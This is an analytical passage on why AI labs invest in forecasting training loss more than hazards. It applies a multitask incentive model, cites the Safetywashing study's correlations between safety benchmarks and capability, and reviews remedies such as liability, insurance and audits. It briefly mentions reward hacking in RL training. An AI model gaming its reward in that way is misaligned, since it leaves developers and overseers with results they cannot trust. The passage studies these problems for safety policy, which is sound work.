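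In a simple version of the model, a worker divides time between a measurable task, m, and an unmeasurable one, u. Pay is

w = αx + β,

where x is the measured result, α is the bonus rate and β is a fixed salary. An hour has the same personal cost on either task, but only an hour on the measurable task earns a bonus. With any positive α, the worker therefore spends all the time on m. With no bonus, the worker is still willing to put in a certain number of hours and will divide them as the employer asks.

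Suppose the worker will put in eight hours for a fixed salary, and the value of the work is m × u, where m and u are the hours spent on the measurable and unmeasurable tasks. Four hours on each task produce a value of 16. A bonus might persuade the worker to put in ten hours, but all ten would go to the measurable task and the value would be zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed salary is best in such cases, where the work is worthless without the unmeasurable part. If that part is useful but not essential, a small bonus may still be worthwhile.

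Research managers at an AI lab face a similar choice about which work to reward. They can check a loss forecast when the training run ends. A hazard forecast is harder to grade, because a good warning may lead the developer to take precautions that prevent the harm, and the warning will then look like a false alarm. Managers who reward proven results will therefore get more work on forecasting loss, even if they care about both. Poor measurement weakens the incentive to forecast hazards, so a lab can seem unmotivated because it doesn't know how to grade the forecasts.

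The model also covers tasks that help each other. If teaching basic skills makes advanced ones easier to teach, rewarding the teaching of basic skills improves both. This may be why OpenAI produced a law of over-optimisation so early, since the same experiments also helped it forecast gains. This benefit does not extend to hazards that need separate experiments.

Holmstrom and Milgrom analysed contracts between an employer and a worker, so applying their result to AI labs is an analogy. Many researchers also work on safety out of conviction or for the respect of their colleagues, and the bonus in the model does not account for these motives.

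### What safety scores measure

One answer to the neglect of unmeasurable work is to create measures of safety and reward developers for scoring well on them. This fails if the scores mostly reflect something other than safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared safety tests with general capability across 26 chat models. They combined each model's results on ordinary capability tests into one score, using the weighting that best captured the differences between models. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety test.

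A correlation of 100% means the models are in the same order on both measures, and −100% means the order is reversed. On every safety test, a higher score means a safer model. The table also gives the correlation with training compute for the 21 models with compute estimates.

| Safety test | Subject | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Moral knowledge | 82% | 82% |
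| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% | 83% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 79% | 80% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting requests written to bypass safeguards | −31% | −15% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% | −67% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% | −91% |

About half of the safety tests in the study mainly tracked general capability. A developer can improve its scores on those tests by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. If a regulator rewarded high scores on TruthfulQA, for example, it would mostly be rewarding developers for making their models more capable, which they already wanted to do.

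A strong correlation with compute, positive or negative, is useful for forecasting because a developer knows the planned compute before training starts. Knowledge of biological weapons rises with compute almost as regularly as anything in the study. This is close to the kind of case missing from the comparison, a hazard that is easy to measure but brings the developer little profit. None of the public forecasts above predicts a planned model's score on this knowledge, which supports the incentive explanation.

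This evidence gives only moderate support. The correlations describe how existing models rank, but they don't predict the next model's score. A model that answers questions about pathogens may also be of little practical help to someone trying to make one. Resistance to jailbreaks has almost no relation to compute, so a developer willing to forecast it would still need to find another way to do so.

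### Whether methods exist because someone paid for them

The missing knowledge may result from weak incentives. On this mixed view, methods for predicting loss exist partly because companies paid for the experiments, and methods for predicting hazards would exist too if someone had paid as much.

Some evidence supports this view. DeepMind had to train over 400 models to correct the 2020 scaling law, and the law of RL gains appeared only after RL had become expensive. At $2 per GPU-hour, the computing for that law cost about $800,000, compared with about $18,000 for the reward-hacking simulator. Any large lab could have afforded the simulator years earlier, so money alone does not explain the delay. Demand for it may have been low until developers began using RL heavily for programming and reward hacking became a much bigger problem.

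The history of µP fits the incentive explanation less well, because the underlying theory came before any obvious profit. Gao and colleagues also gave safety as a motive for their work on over-optimisation. Both lines of research were funded, but a company's expected savings were not the only reason for them. Forecasts of individual skills have been erratic despite spending, so money does not guarantee success.

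The mixed view is hard to refute because its supporters can blame any missing method on too little funding. They could make it testable by naming a hazard, a budget and a deadline, and by counting failure to produce a method as evidence against the view. Without such a test, it is reasonable to believe that more money would produce some useful methods, but not that it would produce one for every hazard.

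### Objections to the comparison

Apart from µP, most of the successful prediction methods extend patterns that developers had already observed in small models, and Kakao tested µP on small models before relying on it. Loss forecasts therefore do not show that labs accept predictions from theory. A lab can, without contradiction, trust a scaling law and doubt a theory about how an AI system might acquire harmful goals. This weakens the inference that labs which predict loss could also predict hazards if they wanted to.

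But labs do not always insist on reliable extrapolation. Kakao extended its learning-rate trend far beyond the range it had measured. A developer willing to do that could also make a rough hazard forecast with a wide margin of error. A slightly wrong learning rate wastes compute, while a developer that wrongly forecasts safety may drop precautions it needs. A rough forecast is therefore a better reason to add precautions than to remove them.

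The cases also come from what labs and researchers chose to publish. A company may hide a good forecasting method from its competitors, or an alarming hazard forecast from regulators and the public. The lack of published hazard forecasts is therefore weak evidence that labs made none. Reported failures to predict things that labs would have profited from predicting are more trustworthy evidence, because a company has little reason to invent a failed training run or an expensive mistake. Selective publication weakens the evidence for neglect more than the evidence for missing knowledge. It may also make loss look easier to predict than it is, if labs publish mainly the forecasts that came true.

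Convention may also matter, separately from incentives and knowledge. The developers who copied GPT-3's training setup had both a financial reason and the means to find a better split between model size and data, so convention explains their mistake better than a lack of incentive or a limit on what anyone could know.

The same could be true of hazards. Developers usually test for dangerous skills after training, and a researcher who learns the job that way may never think of writing down a prediction first. Benchmarks strengthen such habits because researchers use them to judge progress. Ren and colleagues also observe that researchers often label work as safety research because of who did it, without checking whether it makes models safer. It is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to habit, but a lab could find out with little effort by requiring every evaluation team to record its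 expected results before each run. If the forecasts improved quickly, then neither money nor missing theory was the main obstacle.

### Remedies for each diagnosis

If incentives are the problem, the remedy is to make developers bear more of the harm. In the example of the $10 billion accident, a liability law that raised the developer's share of the damage from 5% to 50% would raise the forecast's value to the developer from $5 million to $50 million, well above its $10 million cost.

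Liability works only if the developer can pay and a court can trace the harm to that developer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that major AI developers are "judgment-proof", meaning too poor to pay the damages a court might award. Tracing the harm is the bigger problem. If many AI systems from different companies interact and cause an accident, the victims may be unable to prove which company was responsible.

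Insurance could turn an uncertain future claim into a yearly premium for the developer. An insurer that charged less for safer practices would give developers a reason to adopt them, and it could gather information from many companies. But the insurer has to estimate the risk to set a price. If nobody can forecast a hazard, the insurer may refuse to cover it or base the price on precautions that are easy to see.

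Governments can also set minimum safety standards. In Tsoy's model these raise investment in safety, but strict standards reduce profits and may drive the supplier out of the market. Audits can show whether a developer meets a standard. They could also make forecasts more honest if developers had to submit their predictions before training and auditors compared them with the results. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable.

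If knowledge is the problem, researchers need money, computing power and better measurements. Ganguli and colleagues proposed funding the development of tools that search for unknown capabilities, not only known ones. They also wanted a systematic study of how often capabilities appear abruptly and whether there are warning signs beforehand. In their experience, abrupt jumps occurred in a minority of tasks but were not especially rare.

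They also recommended giving academics subsidised computing, and pointed out that training a model like GPT-3 cost roughly $1 million to $10 million, compared with $5 billion to build the Large Hadron Collider. The leading models have since become far more expensive, but much of the work on predicting loss and training failures used small models. For new safety tests, Ren and colleagues recommend reporting the correlation with capability, so that users can see whether a better score reflects more than an increase in model size.

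Each remedy can fail if the diagnosis is wrong. Heavier liability cannot produce a forecast that nobody knows how to make, and it may lead companies to collect impressive but uninformative test scores. Research grants may produce a good method that no developer has a reason to use. Either remedy alone would probably achieve little for the hazards at the bottom of the comparison, which are hard to measure and unprofitable to predict.

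Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that while some tasks are still poorly measured, an employer can separate them from the job with the easily measured tasks and offer strong rewards only for that job. A lab could likewise give hazard forecasting to a team with a secure budget and no bonus for releasing models on time.

The employer can also restrict competing activities instead of rewarding the neglected one. OpenAI's proposal that developers produce a safety case before continuing an RL run does this. A developer that cannot continue without one has less to gain from skipping the analysis, even if nobody can yet grade its forecasts. The drawback is that this requirement delays every run, including those that would have been harmless.
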